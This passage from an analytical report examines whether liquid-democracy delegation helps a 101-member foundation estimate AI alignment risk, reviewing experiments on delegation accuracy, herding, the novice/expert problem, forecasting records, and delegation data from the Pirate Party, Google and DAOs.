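The survey counts Ruth's estimate six times, and the results don't show this. A reader who sees six out of ten people agree exactly may well take this as strong support for the estimate.

If the five followers delegate to Ruth instead, the group's mean is still 54%, but the record now shows that she has six votes and four others have one each. Anyone can recalculate the mean with Ruth counted once and see that it drops by 16 points.

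Counting Ruth once isn't necessarily right either. If the five had each checked her past work, their trust would be evidence that she is a good judge, though not new evidence about alignment. If she were right about 92% of the time and the other four were each right 60% of the time, the ideal weighting for independent yes-or-no votes would give her vote about six times the weight of each of theirs. Open delegation lets the group debate whether she is that accurate, because it shows that all six answers came from her.

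This advantage is limited because the record shows only the deference that members declare. If Ruth took her 70% from a colleague, or if Omar adopts her view and then votes himself instead of delegating, the dependence stays as hidden as it would in a survey. A survey could also collect much of the same information by asking respondents whose judgment they relied on, as Clarke wants people to do with AI timelines.

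People must also use the record properly, and experiments suggest that many would not. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) reviews earlier research in which people treated overlapping information as if it were independent. Enke and Zimmermann found in 2017 that people did this even in simple tasks where the overlap followed a mechanical rule. Readers would probably still be impressed by "six out of ten" even if Ruth's weight were printed next to her name.

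### When openness creates new herding

Public delegation counts show who is popular, and members can easily mistake popularity for competence. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which people chose songs to download after seeing what others had downloaded. Across several separate markets with the same songs, the popularity rankings bore little relation to one another. Which songs became hits depended largely on early downloads.

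Songs are partly a matter of taste, and listeners can hear a song before judging it. A member who can't evaluate alignment research has less to go on, so the number of delegations someone already has may influence that member more. If Ruth gets her first five delegations from close friends, the next member may see only that she leads. The record that shows six votes rest on Ruth's judgment can therefore also lead another member to delegate to her.

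Defenders of deference can reply that the worst herding happens among equals, who all listen to one another. Suppose Ruth's five followers repeat her own estimate of 70% back to her, and she forgets that they got it from her. If she treats each of them as an independent judge who is right 60% of the time, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 five times and moves from 70% to about 95%. Her followers then adopt 95%, and she hears that too. This loop can't form when novices defer to experts but experts don't defer to novices, because Ruth then doesn't treat her followers' agreement as evidence. Delegation suits this arrangement because followers can hand over their votes without announcing opinions that Ruth might mistake for independent evidence.

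The reply is correct about loops, but a cascade can lead a group to the wrong answer without them. In the 1992 model, influence runs only from earlier voters to later ones, and the group still ends up wrong 37% of the time. Ruth's estimate also gets counted six times even when deference runs one way. And experts defer to other experts, often on the parts of the subject they know least, so deference may run one way into a small field like alignment research but in circles within it.

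### Safeguards

The simplest protection against herding is to collect a private estimate from every member before anyone sees the others'. Members can then discuss the question and revise their estimates, and the foundation can keep both figures. The experiments suggest using the first estimates for the group's average and the revised ones for decisions that members make alone. A member who intends to delegate may have only a guess, and the group need not count it. Collecting estimates privately does not remove the influence of what members absorbed in previous years.

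During delegation, the system can hide how many votes each delegate holds until voting closes. Ines then couldn't tell whether Ruth already had too many, but a cap would let the system turn Ines away once Ruth reached the limit, without showing how popular anyone else is. Final voters should vote simultaneously. If they must speak in turn, the least senior should go first.

Each final voter should also name the people and papers that most influenced their answer. These lists will be incomplete, because people forget where they got an idea and may prefer to think it was their own. Readers are bad at correcting for overlap, so whoever runs the vote should publish two results, one with full weights and one with each named source counted once. In the example with Ruth, the results would be 54% and 38%. A gap that wide means the answer depends heavily on trust in Ruth, so the foundation should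 examine her reasons before it spends the money.

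## Whether people delegate to better judges

Publishing both results would show the foundation how much its answer depends on trust in Ruth, but not whether that trust is justified. The case for delegation depends on such trust usually being justified, but the people with the most reason to delegate know the least about the subject, so they are poorly equipped to tell a good judge from a bad one.

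### Choosing between two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. Two people who both claim expertise contradict each other, and a novice has to decide whom to believe without relying on any opinion of his own about the subject. The worry is as old as Plato, whose Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Hardwig called a layperson's trust in experts at least partly blind. Goldman is more hopeful. A novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than the other's, and he suggests five kinds of evidence:

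- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who can assess the experts, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Ines can easily find arguments about AI risk, but she can't check most of their premises. Suppose Omar tells her that developers will still be able to read a model's reasoning when models are much stronger, and Lena denies it. Ines can at least notice whether Lena rebuts each of Omar's points while he leaves hers unanswered. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence that Lena knows more, since greater knowledge would explain why she did better. He trusts speed and polish much less, because a skilled debater can have both without knowing more. The test probably works less well for alignment than for most subjects, because when both sides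 are describing systems that nobody has built, neither is likely to run out of replies.

Counting the experts on each side can mislead when their opinions are correlated. In Goldman's example, a guru has followers who believe whatever he believes, so a novice who counts them all counts the guru's opinion many times. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that relying on such counts is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle behind the example, that opinions which aren't independent add nothing. He seems right to reject it, at least when the followers checked the guru's work before choosing him.

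Credentials pose a different problem. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because universities and professional bodies certify people who have mastered the methods and accepted the claims that the certifiers consider fundamental. That is reassuring in a settled field. But given the split Field found on alignment, if Ines relied on credentials there, she would be choosing a school of thought as much as a level of skill.

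Interests are easier to find out about, but they don't all favor the same view of the risk. An employee of an AI company may gain from playing down the danger, while a safety researcher's grants may depend on other people being concerned about it.

Goldman also distinguishes two senses of "expert", which helps explain why the problem is so hard here. In the weaker sense, an expert knows the evidence in a field and what its leading researchers think of it. Ines could check this to some extent, for instance by asking Ruth for the best argument against her own view and then asking Omar whether she had stated it fairly. In the stronger sense, an expert must also have largely true beliefs about the field's main questions, which nobody can check for alignment without knowing who is right about it.

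*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. According to the paper, novices can't expect to settle the issue themselves because experts are better trained, but trying to identify a reliable expert probably won't reliably give novices a better justified judgment. Finding out how well people choose in practice requires experiments.

### Choosing among acquaintances

Delegators usually have an easier task than Goldman's novice, because they can pick someone they know instead of deciding between two strangers. Berinsky and colleagues studied such choices among 168 people in six groups of 14 to 50. The groups came from a university class, a research department, two company workshops and two academic conferences, so their members knew one another at least slightly.

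Participants read a short description of a topic, such as recognising flags or predicting basketball results. Before seeing the eight yes-or-no questions on it, they chose either to answer themselves or to name someone in the group to answer for them. At the end, they also answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could count the same people's votes with and without delegation. There were 15 topics, though five of the six groups did only four each. People delegated in 505 of 1,096 cases (46%), ranging from 22% for flags to 80% for basketball.

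Less competent people delegated more often. The odds of delegating were roughly a fifth lower for each extra ten percentage points of competence. People also tended to favour better judges as delegates, but only weakly. The rank correlation between potential delegates' competence and how strongly people favoured them was 0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two orderings match perfectly.

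Revel's doctoral thesis, *Diversity and Expertise in Representative Governance* (2023), covers the same experiments and shows where the delegations went. The table lists her figures beside each group's share of the participants.

| Average competence | Share of participants | Share of delegations received |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 16% | 16% |
| 60% | 32% | 21% |
| 75% | 35% | 32% |
| 88% | 17% | 31% |

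The best judges received nearly twice as many delegations as they would have if people had chosen at random, while the worst judges, who did worse than a coin toss, received about as many as expected by chance. Averaged over the delegations, delegates were right about 71% of the time, compared with 67% for participants as a whole. Even the most competent participants picked someone from a less competent group in 64% of their delegations. People probably chose better than these figures suggest, because eight questions give only a rough measure of competence, and measurement error weakens any correlation between competence and delegations received.

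Delegation raised the average competence behind each vote by about 3 percentage points, which was far too consistent to be luck. The evidence that it improved the groups' decisions is weaker. Their answers were right about 3 points more often than under direct voting, but Revel reports a p-value of 0.23, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear in almost a quarter of such studies even if delegation made no difference. She concludes that any advantage is small, and it varied a great deal between topics.

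Votes seldom concentrated on one person. Only about 5% of those who cast their own votes received five or more delegations, and the number of people needed to control half the votes was roughly the square root of the group's size, which would be about ten in the foundation's group of 101. The exception was at a conference with 36 participants, where one person held more than half the votes on how far various tennis players would get at Wimbledon. Sport may encourage this, since everyone tends to know who the fans are. Votes could easily concentrate in the same way in a group with one famous alignment researcher.

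People can also choose a delegate who never votes. In a separate survey, Revel asked 117 members of her institute at MIT how the institute should be run and let them delegate any question. About 19% of the delegates they chose did not take part.

### When everybody knows who the experts are

Mooers and colleagues tested whether people delegate the right amount when finding an expert is not a problem. In their first experiment, 300 participants, mostly students, played an online guessing game in groups of five with one expert or groups of fifteen with three. A computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box and gave each player a hint about the colour, along with the chance that the hint was right. That chance was always 70% for experts and a random figure between 50% and 70% for everyone else. In some rounds non-experts could vote or delegate to a randomly chosen expert, and in others they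 could vote or abstain. After each round the players learned where the prize was and how the votes had split.

In the best equilibrium, non-experts delegate 22% of the time in the small groups and 16% in the large ones. The participants delegated between two and three and a half times as often. But they abstained at close to the corresponding equilibrium rate, which is about 40% for non-experts.

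The explicit percentages might have caused the excess. Someone who reads that her hint is 55% reliable and the expert's 70% will naturally compare the two numbers and forget about the other voters. The team therefore ran a second experiment, with 550 people recruited online, in which nobody knew any percentages. Participants watched 300 dots on a screen for one second. Most dots moved at random, but 3% or 5% moved together, and participants said whether these were going left or right. Groups had 5, 15 or 125 members, and the experts were the 20% of each group who had scored best on the previous 40 tasks.

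Participants again delegated much more often than they abstained: 60% more often in the groups of fifteen and more than twice as often in the groups of five. They estimated their own accuracy well. On the easier version, they were right 59% of the time on average and guessed 58%. But they overestimated the experts' accuracy, guessing 71% when it was 63%.

Overrating an expert by eight points, as the participants did, can make a harmful delegation look useful. Take a group of five with one expert who is right 63% of the time and four others who are right 58% of the time, the average for non-experts on the easier version. By the method used earlier for the committee of five, a first delegation helps only if the expert is right more than about 66% of the time, so nobody in this group should delegate. If the expert were as good as the participants believed, one of the four should. People could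 easily make a larger mistake about an alignment researcher, who has no score to check.

### How much accuracy the groups lost

In the first experiment, Mooers and colleagues found that delegation did slightly worse than direct voting in three of four comparisons, while abstention did as well as direct voting or slightly better in all four. None of the differences was statistically significant. A calculation for the groups of five, using the accuracies from the game, shows why.

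| What the four non-experts do | Group is right |
|---|---|
| All vote | 71.7% |
| Delegate when below 54.3% (best equilibrium) | 73.1% |
| Delegate when below 60% (half of the time) | 71.8% |
| Delegate half of the time, whatever their accuracy | 70.6% |

Real participants fell between the last two rows, since they delegated too much but delegated more often when their hints were poor. The results in the table span 2.5 percentage points. Each version of the experiment produced 240 decisions by groups of five under each rule, and with that many decisions, chance alone typically shifts the share of correct answers by about 3 points. Reliably detecting the 1.4-point gap between direct voting and the best equilibrium would take roughly 10,000 decisions.

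Delegation and direct voting also gave the same answer more than 70% of the time, and those decisions can't show which rule is better. Mooers and colleagues therefore studied the rest by bootstrapping. They simulated each experiment 100,000 times, each time drawing participants at random from their data, allowing repeats, and forming them into new groups. In each simulation, they recorded which rule was right more often when the two disagreed.

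| Experiment and group size | Replays in which direct voting beat delegation | Replays in which direct voting beat abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured boxes, 5 | 70% | 44% |
| Coloured boxes, 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Moving dots, 5 | 87% | 58% |
| Moving dots, 15 | 97% | 69% |
| Moving dots, 125 | 95% | 48% |

These percentages are shares of replays, not of decisions. The 87% means that direct voting came out ahead, by any margin, in 87% of the replays. In the most common result for that group size, direct voting was right in 54% of the disagreements and delegation in 46%. Since the two rules disagreed in about a quarter of decisions, delegation reduced overall accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

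Replaying the data also cannot add evidence that the original participants did not provide. The figures for the coloured boxes are weak, given that 50% would mean no difference. They average two versions of the experiment, which gave quite different results for groups of five (85% and 55%). The moving dots provide much firmer evidence against delegation in groups of 5 and 15, but the result for 125 people rests on a single group under each rule.

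### Why people delegate too much but abstain about right

Stigma doesn't seem to explain this. If people delegated because abstaining can look like cowardice while delegating looks responsible, they would have abstained too little, but in the first experiment they abstained about as often as they should. There is also little sign that non-experts delegated to strengthen the experts against too many ill-informed voters. If they had, they should have responded when the feedback showed how many others had delegated in the previous round, and they hardly did.

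Mooers and colleagues think people overlook the harm of concentrating votes. In their account, someone considering delegation compares herself with the expert and overlooks what everyone else is doing, whereas someone considering abstention asks who will be left to vote. The choices of well-informed players are consistent with this. In groups of five, over 37% of non-experts whose hints were at least 65% reliable delegated, but only 9% abstained. The expert was barely more reliable than they were, so delegating gave up a good independent judgment for almost no gain.

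Abstention is therefore a serious alternative for a group like the foundation's. Abstaining in effect delegates to everyone who still votes, and the group loses very little by it even when one member is outstanding. In a group of five with a single expert who is right 90% of the time, the best equilibria under abstention and delegation differ by less than a hundredth of a percent, because the other four can abstain and leave the decision to the expert. In a group of 101, Ines's abstention would add very little to Ruth's influence, which is a disadvantage if Ruth is exceptional and a protection if she is not.

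Mooers and colleagues found no advantage to delegation in an example with one expert and two non-experts whose signals sometimes coincide completely. Correlation could have favoured delegation, because it leaves less information in the votes that delegators give up, but the best result under each rule was the same. Three voters are too few to settle the question for a whole field that shares a framework, but the example shows that people who suspect their opinions are second-hand can often help just by not voting.

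### Why the two teams draw different conclusions

Experiments by Berinsky and colleagues and by Mooers and colleagues differ much less in their raw results than in the conclusions the teams drew. Berinsky and colleagues found that delegation was about 3 points better than direct voting, and they consider their experiments good news for liquid democracy. Mooers and colleagues mostly found delegation slightly worse, and they say their experiments favour direct voting, with or without abstention. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance when the teams simply compared how often the groups were right.

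Berinsky and colleagues tested whether people behave as their theorems about large groups require, and people largely did. Those theorems guarantee little about a group of 30. Mooers and colleagues instead compared people's choices with the best possible ones in groups of a fixed size, which is a harder standard to meet and probably more relevant to a foundation with 101 members.

The tasks also differed. The players with coloured boxes were right between 50% (chance) and 70% of the time, so delegating could help only a little. Competence varied far more on the quiz topics, where about a sixth of the participants averaged 43%, so replacing their votes with almost anyone else's would help. A group judging alignment might be more like the quiz participants if some members know the research well and others have been misled by films or advertising.

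Mooers and colleagues told participants truthfully who the experts were, and delegation still did not help. In real groups, members must find the experts themselves, which should make delegation work even less well. However, the participants were strangers and the experts were labelled at random, so participants couldn't draw on what colleagues know about one another, which liquid democracy is supposed to exploit. Members of the quiz groups could, and their modest tendency to delegate to better judges is the best evidence that such knowledge helps.

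Incentives may also explain some of the gap. Mooers and colleagues paid for correct answers. The quiz participants had no such reward, and delegating let them postpone eight questions, so some may have delegated out of boredom. They may also have taken less care over the delegated questions when these came back at the end, which would make direct voting look less accurate than it was. Berinsky and colleagues checked how long people spent on the questions and were satisfied with their method, but an experiment that let people delegate to acquaintances and paid them for correct answers would be more convincing.

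The biggest difference between alignment and the subjects of both studies is feedback. Colleagues learn who understands basketball because games finish and people talk about them afterwards. In the moving-dots study, participants qualified as experts through 40 tasks with known answers. The foundation's members have no comparable feedback, so even a correlation of 0.17 may be too much to expect.

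### Track records and long-range AI risk

Ines could fall back on the last item in Goldman's list and choose whoever has forecast best on questions that already have answers. This would help only if people who are accurate on such questions also judge distant risks better. Nobody can test that directly yet, but researchers can check whether accurate short-range forecasters tend to give high or low estimates of long-range risk.

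In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and subject specialists estimated the probabilities of catastrophes by 2100 and of events only a few years away. The two groups disagreed widely about the catastrophes. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%. In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts on short-range questions that had resolved. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and participants' accuracy was not clearly related to how high they had put the long-range risks.

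A result like this means that Lena's good score on short-range questions gives Ines no reason to move towards Lena's camp. Suppose half of the forecasters who fear a catastrophe score well, and so do half of those who don't. Lena was then equally likely to score well whichever camp she belonged to. Her score does suggest that she is careful with evidence and probabilities.

The absence of a relation may be partly because many of the questions had little to do with AI, and because a few years of forecasts can't distinguish between people of similar skill. On some AI questions the specialists, who were more worried, did less badly than the superforecasters. Specialists had given an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. This is some evidence for trusting the specialists on the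 speed of AI progress, but much weaker evidence for trusting them on alignment, because someone can be right that AI will soon be very capable and wrong about whether developers can control it.

Forecasting records are more useful for choosing within a camp than between camps. Ines could find the most accurate forecaster among those who expect alignment to be hard and the most accurate among those who don't, then compare their reasons, or divide her vote between them if the system allows it. She could also ask both for forecasts on questions where their views of alignment lead to different predictions. Suppose Lena expects that a method for detecting deception in today's models will fail on the next generation, and Omar expects it to keep working. Ines can't evaluate either argument now, but she may be able to check the result in a year. She would learn more about whom to trust on alignment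 from a dozen such forecasts than from a hundred about car deliveries, though they would still concern systems weaker than the ones she has to vote on.

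## What delegation platforms have recorded

Checking a dozen forecasts over a year takes more effort than most people put into a vote. Several organisations have let people delegate their votes for years, and the records show how much effort voters and delegates made. The main records come from a political party, a company and a set of cryptocurrency projects.

| Where | Period | Size | How much people delegated |
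|---|---|---|---|
| German Pirate Party | August 2010 to November 2013 | 13,836 registered users, 6,517 proposals | 14,964 delegations |
| Google | March 2012 to February 2015 | About 15,000 voters, 370 questions | 3.6% of votes |
| 18 cryptocurrency projects | January 2021 to December 2023 | Over 250,000 voters, 1,700 proposals | 17% of voting tokens |

The last column measures something different in each row. Pirate Party members could name different delegates for different topics, so the number of delegations doesn't show how many members delegated.

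### The Pirate Party's super-voters

The Pirate Party used LiquidFeedback to gauge its members' opinions, for example when drafting its programme. In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015) analysed daily copies of the party's database, which held almost half a million votes. Members voted under pseudonyms, but anyone in the party could see how each pseudonym had voted.

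Most voters had no delegations, while a few had many. Only 38 people ever voted with more than 100 delegations. The inequality grew over time, as small circles of members who delegated to one another gave way to super-voters who did not delegate back. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* cites a Der Spiegel report that one super-voter's "vote was like a decree", although he held no party office. Members began to argue about whether the system was still democratic, and many stopped using it.

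Kling and colleagues distinguish between a voter's potential power and exercised power. A voter has potential power if their weight is large enough to settle the result either way, given how everyone else voted. They exercise it if the result would have been different without them and the votes they carry. Suppose Ruth holds 41 of the foundation's 101 votes and the other 60 split 34 to 26 in favour of a motion. Ruth has potential power because she can pass or defeat the motion. She exercises it only if she votes no, because the motion would pass without her.

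Potential power rose roughly in proportion to weight, but exercised power rose much more slowly. On average, voters who could decide a result reversed it only about a third of the time. With all delegated votes subtracted, 84.9% of the results stayed the same.

They conclude that super-voters used their power wisely and made the system more stable. The figures do show restraint, but restraint is wise only if the majority was right. An expert who never overrules the other voters adds nothing to the group's accuracy. The 84.9% figure comes from subtracting delegated votes, which simulates a vote in which every delegator stays at home. Nobody knows how those members would have voted themselves.

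Social pressure may explain some of the restraint. Members who later attracted many delegations had approved proposals about as often as anyone else, but they approved more often once they held those votes. A statistical model that Kling and colleagues fitted to the data predicts a yes 69% of the time from someone with one vote and 76% of the time from someone with 100. Proposals typically needed two thirds of the votes, and many finished not far above that. If 710 votes are in favour and 290 against, a delegate with about 65 votes can bring the proposal down to the threshold by voting no. Under simple majority rule, that would take 420 votes. Kling and colleagues suspect that super-voters disliked defeating a proposal single-handedly in public. Ruth might feel the same reluctance on a panel about AI risk, and she would feel it most when the panel needed her judgment, because that is when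 it would differ most from everyone else's.

Before delegating, members had agreed with their chosen delegates on only 61% of the proposals they both voted on, compared with 51% for two random voters. This is a problem for a party whose members want delegates to represent their views. It matters less for factual questions, because a delegate who always agreed with a member could not correct that member's mistakes, but disagreement doesn't show that the delegate knows more. Delegates also voted more often, with a median of 64 votes, compared with 42 for members who had delegated at least once and 8 for all voters.

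The data also bear on whether people vote independently. Kling and colleagues compared five formulas for predicting how often a voter of a given weight could decide the result. The two that assume members share a tendency to approve or reject each proposal predicted better (squared errors of 0.6 and 0.9) than the three that treat members as independent (1.3 to 2.3). This is unsurprising, since some proposals are more popular than others, and it can't show whether members made the same mistakes. But a group that assumed independent votes would probably misjudge Ruth's power.

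### Food votes at Google

*Google Votes* (Hardt and Lopes, 2015) describes a system that a few Google engineers built on the company's internal social network. Staff cast over 87,000 votes in three years, more than 73,000 of them about food. The project's leaders chose food because employees cared about it and a failure would not harm the business.

At a food fair in September 2013, and in the week after it, almost 4,600 employees cast over 62,000 votes on which snacks to stock in the office kitchens, and 4.7% of those votes were delegated. The fair must therefore have produced about nine in ten of all the delegated votes in the three years. On everything else, only about 1% of votes were delegated.

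Hardt and Lopes consider the overall delegation rate of 3.6% significant for people who had never heard of delegated voting. It is probably a poor guide to how often people would delegate a judgment about alignment, because people choosing crisps already know which ones they like. Some employees did have a reason to rely on someone else's judgment. One vegan employee advertised his expertise on a vegan mailing list, and 14 people delegated to him. In the quiz experiments by Berinsky and colleagues, where many people knew that they didn't know the answers, participants delegated almost half the time.

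The foundation can learn more from the system's design than from its delegation rate. Hardt and Lopes propose requiring every such system to let people see how their delegates use their votes. This one messaged people whenever a delegate used their votes, and anyone who disagreed could vote directly instead. A delegate who didn't want to send these messages could cast a "personal vote", which counted only once.

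Google Votes made every vote visible to all employees, but the rule requires less than that. Hardt and Lopes point out that a system could keep votes private by default and disclose only the votes of people who choose to accept delegations. That would suit a panel on AI risk that includes employees of AI companies. They could vote without their employers finding out, as long as they accepted no delegations.

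### Organisations run by token holders

Members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), typically a cryptocurrency project, make decisions by voting through software on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Each token they hold carries one vote, and tokens can be bought and sold. According to *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?*, many DAOs introduced delegation because small holders may lack the time and knowledge to vote well and are tempted to leave the work to others.

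Hall and Miyazaki, in *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?*, studied 18 DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain. On average, holders delegated 17% of the voting tokens, and the delegations clustered on the most popular delegates. In a shorter account of the study with the same title, Hall adds that the average delegate voted on only 33% of proposals. Someone who delegated to an average delegate would therefore have had no say in about two-thirds of decisions, whereas most models of liquid democracy assume that the final voter votes.

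Low turnout also gives delegates with modest weight more power. Hall found that even the largest delegates usually held a small fraction of all tokens in circulation, but a much larger share of the votes cast, because so many other tokens went unused. If Ruth holds 11 of the foundation's 101 votes and everyone takes part, she has 11% of the total. If members cast only 30 votes, including her 11, she has 37%. A cap that looks safe at full turnout can therefore fail when few people vote.

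Small holders delegated more than large ones, and addresses that had voted often delegated more than those that had not. Delegation thus did more to give active people another way to take part than to bring in inactive ones. It is unlikely to get opinions from foundation members who don't answer its emails.

Delegates who voted more often received more tokens, which Hall and Miyazaki take as a sign that people choose delegates based on some information. That is reasonable, but participation is the easiest thing to look up about a delegate. Ines can use Ruth's voting record to predict whether Ruth will vote, but not whether she will be right.

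Some of the projects set up online hubs that helped holders find delegates. Hall and Miyazaki compared how delegation and voting changed in these projects after a hub opened with how they changed over the same period in projects without a new hub. They estimate that hubs substantially increased both. The comparison removes trends that affected every project, such as a boom in token prices, but not the effects of anything else a project did to raise participation at the same time. A project that builds a hub is probably making other efforts too.

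Financial rewards also increase delegation, at least for a while. Hall reports in *The Effects of Retroactive Rewards on Participating in Online Governance* that addresses rewarded for past participation went on to delegate more of their tokens, mostly to others rather than to themselves. The effect was stronger for small holders. This only partly helps a group that wants accurate judgments, because someone who delegates in the hope of another reward has little reason to choose the delegate carefully. Paying delegates to vote, which Hall also recommends, seems more useful.

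### Ranked lists of delegates

Many token holders who want to delegate look for a delegate on a website called Tally, which by default lists delegates in order of the voting power they already have. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, argue that this order gives the most powerful delegates even more power, because newcomers choose from the top of the list.

The data, which run to June 2025, show concentration. At the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives blockchain addresses readable names, one delegate controlled half of the delegated voting power. At Compound, a lending project, 13 delegates held more than half, and at Uniswap, a token exchange, 16 did. Wealth distorts these figures because they count tokens, so one rich delegator can outweigh thousands of poor ones. Counting accounts instead avoids this. ENS accounts made about 82,000 delegations to somebody else,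 and the three most popular delegates received about a fifth of them.

Uniswap looks quite different by that count. Messias and Ide measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. The coefficient for the number of delegators per delegate was only 0.08 at Uniswap, which they read as a broad base of support. But 92% of the delegations in their Uniswap network went from an account to itself, so the even spread probably reflects thousands of people who had no delegator but themselves. When Messias and Ide left out delegates with a single delegator, the coefficient rose to 0.71.

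None of this proves that the order of the list caused the concentration. The delegates at the top may be there because they vote more or because people had heard of them elsewhere. Messias and Ide cite a study by Bongaerts and others in which Uniswap delegates with ties to major venture capital firms attracted more than their share of delegations. Their evidence for the effect of ranking itself comes from research on online shops, where a product's position influences what people buy. Tally already offers a random order as an option, so it could test the effect by making that order the default for half its visitors. Hall advises DAOs not to sort delegates by the votes they already hold. That seems sensible even without a test, because a random order does no harm and newcomers can learn only who is popular from the present one.

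Messias and Ide also asked whether delegates care about the same things as the people they represent. They linked 391 blockchain addresses to accounts on discussion forums, then used AI models to extract each person's interests from about 15,000 posts. The voters fell into five groups, including one concerned mainly with finances and another with the rules of governance. They conclude that delegations often fail to match holders' interests, but they give no rate of mismatch, so it is hard to know how seriously to take the finding. Two people can also care about the same topic and want opposite things. For a panel on AI risk, an interest in the same topic would be a good reason to choose a delegate, but agreement with their conclusion would be a bad one.

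### Delegations that people can override

Grossi and Nitsche (2025), in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, object to judging liquid democracy by how many delegations each person holds at one moment. In LiquidFeedback, which Nitsche helped develop, members often choose a delegate long before anyone raises a particular question. They may then vote on that question themselves, so someone with 10,000 delegations may cast far fewer than 10,000 votes.

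Grossi and Nitsche call the 10,001 votes this person could cast their potential weight. They propose using expected weight instead, which is the average number of votes the person casts when voting. Suppose every other member votes directly with probability p, independently of the rest. A vote d steps away reaches this person only if its owner and everyone in between abstain, which has probability (1 − p)^d. The expected weight is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities over everyone whose delegation leads to this person.

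How the delegations are arranged then matters a great deal. The table shows the formula's results for Ruth, whose potential weight is 41, when her 40 delegators all name her directly and when they form a single chain, in which each names the next and the last names Ruth.

| Chance that each delegator votes | Expected weight, all direct | Expected weight, single chain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 2 |
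| 10% | 37 | 10 |
| 1% | 41 | 34 |

In a long chain, someone between Ruth and a distant delegator will probably vote, casting the votes passed to them before those votes reach Ruth. Grossi and Nitsche conclude that letting people pass votes on tends to spread power, and that direct delegation to well-known figures is the greater danger. They warn that limiting the length of chains, or reducing a vote's weight at each step as viscous democracy does, could backfire by encouraging everyone to delegate directly to the person they expect to vote.

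Grossi and Nitsche are right that potential weight exaggerates influence, but the size of the exaggeration depends on how often delegators vote themselves. If one delegator in ten does, Ruth still expects to cast 37 of her 41 votes when the delegations are direct. The networks that Messias and Ide mapped are mostly of this kind, with short paths leading to a few hubs. Grossi and Nitsche offer a model rather than records from a platform, and they acknowledge that real people are not all equally likely to vote. On alignment, members who delegate because they know little are the least likely to vote themselves. The objection is weaker against the Pirate Party study, because Kling and colleagues calculated power from the weights in actual votes.

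### How far the records apply to AI risk

These platforms recorded who took part, how much power they had and whom they agreed with. They rarely recorded whether a decision was correct, and often there was no correct answer, because votes on matters such as a party programme or a choice of snacks express what voters want. DAOs are a more promising source of evidence because they also vote on matters with measurable results, such as how much risk a lending project should accept. Researchers could score some of those decisions years later and compare the delegates' judgments with those of the people who chose them.

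The subjects voted on also have little to do with AI alignment. The Hoover Institution (2025), introducing a video by Hall, lists AI oversight among the real-world applications of liquid democracy, but describes no particular vote and gives no results.

Participation will probably be low in votes on AI risk too. DAO members left most proposals to others even though they had money at stake, and people voting on an alignment forecast have no such incentive. A foundation with 101 members can at least telephone the delegates who haven't voted. It should also publish each delegate's turnout, since a delegate who votes a third of the time does little for the people who rely on them.

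Old delegations are a related problem. If Ines names Ruth in January and Ruth takes a job at an AI company in June, the delegation stands until Ines withdraws it. LiquidFeedback's developers later added an option to remove inactive users automatically. The foundation could go further and let every delegation lapse after six months unless the member renews it. Some votes would be lost, but mostly those of people who had stopped paying attention, and evidence about AI goes out of date quickly.

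Visibility should matter at least as much in a field with a few celebrities as it does among token holders, and it also makes prominent delegates easier to target. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* points out that super-voters are more exposed to bribery and can settle matters among themselves in private. A company that wanted lenient licensing rules would find it much easier to lobby three delegates than 101 members. Members could withdraw their votes once they noticed, but the decision might already have been made.

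The tendency to side with the majority, which Kling and colleagues saw among the Pirates, may also appear in very different settings. Messias and Ide cite research on DAOs by Fang and others, which found that people who received delegations became more engaged but could also become more inclined to follow the majority. Hiding the running totals until voting closes, as Google Votes did, would at least keep delegates from seeing which side was ahead.

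The amounts of concentration are much less transferable to an AI panel. In a DAO, one large token holder can create a super-voter by delegating once, which can't happen where each member has one vote. Google's low rate of delegation also doesn't suggest that members of an AI panel would keep their votes, because they couldn't check the answers they were choosing between or rely on personal taste.
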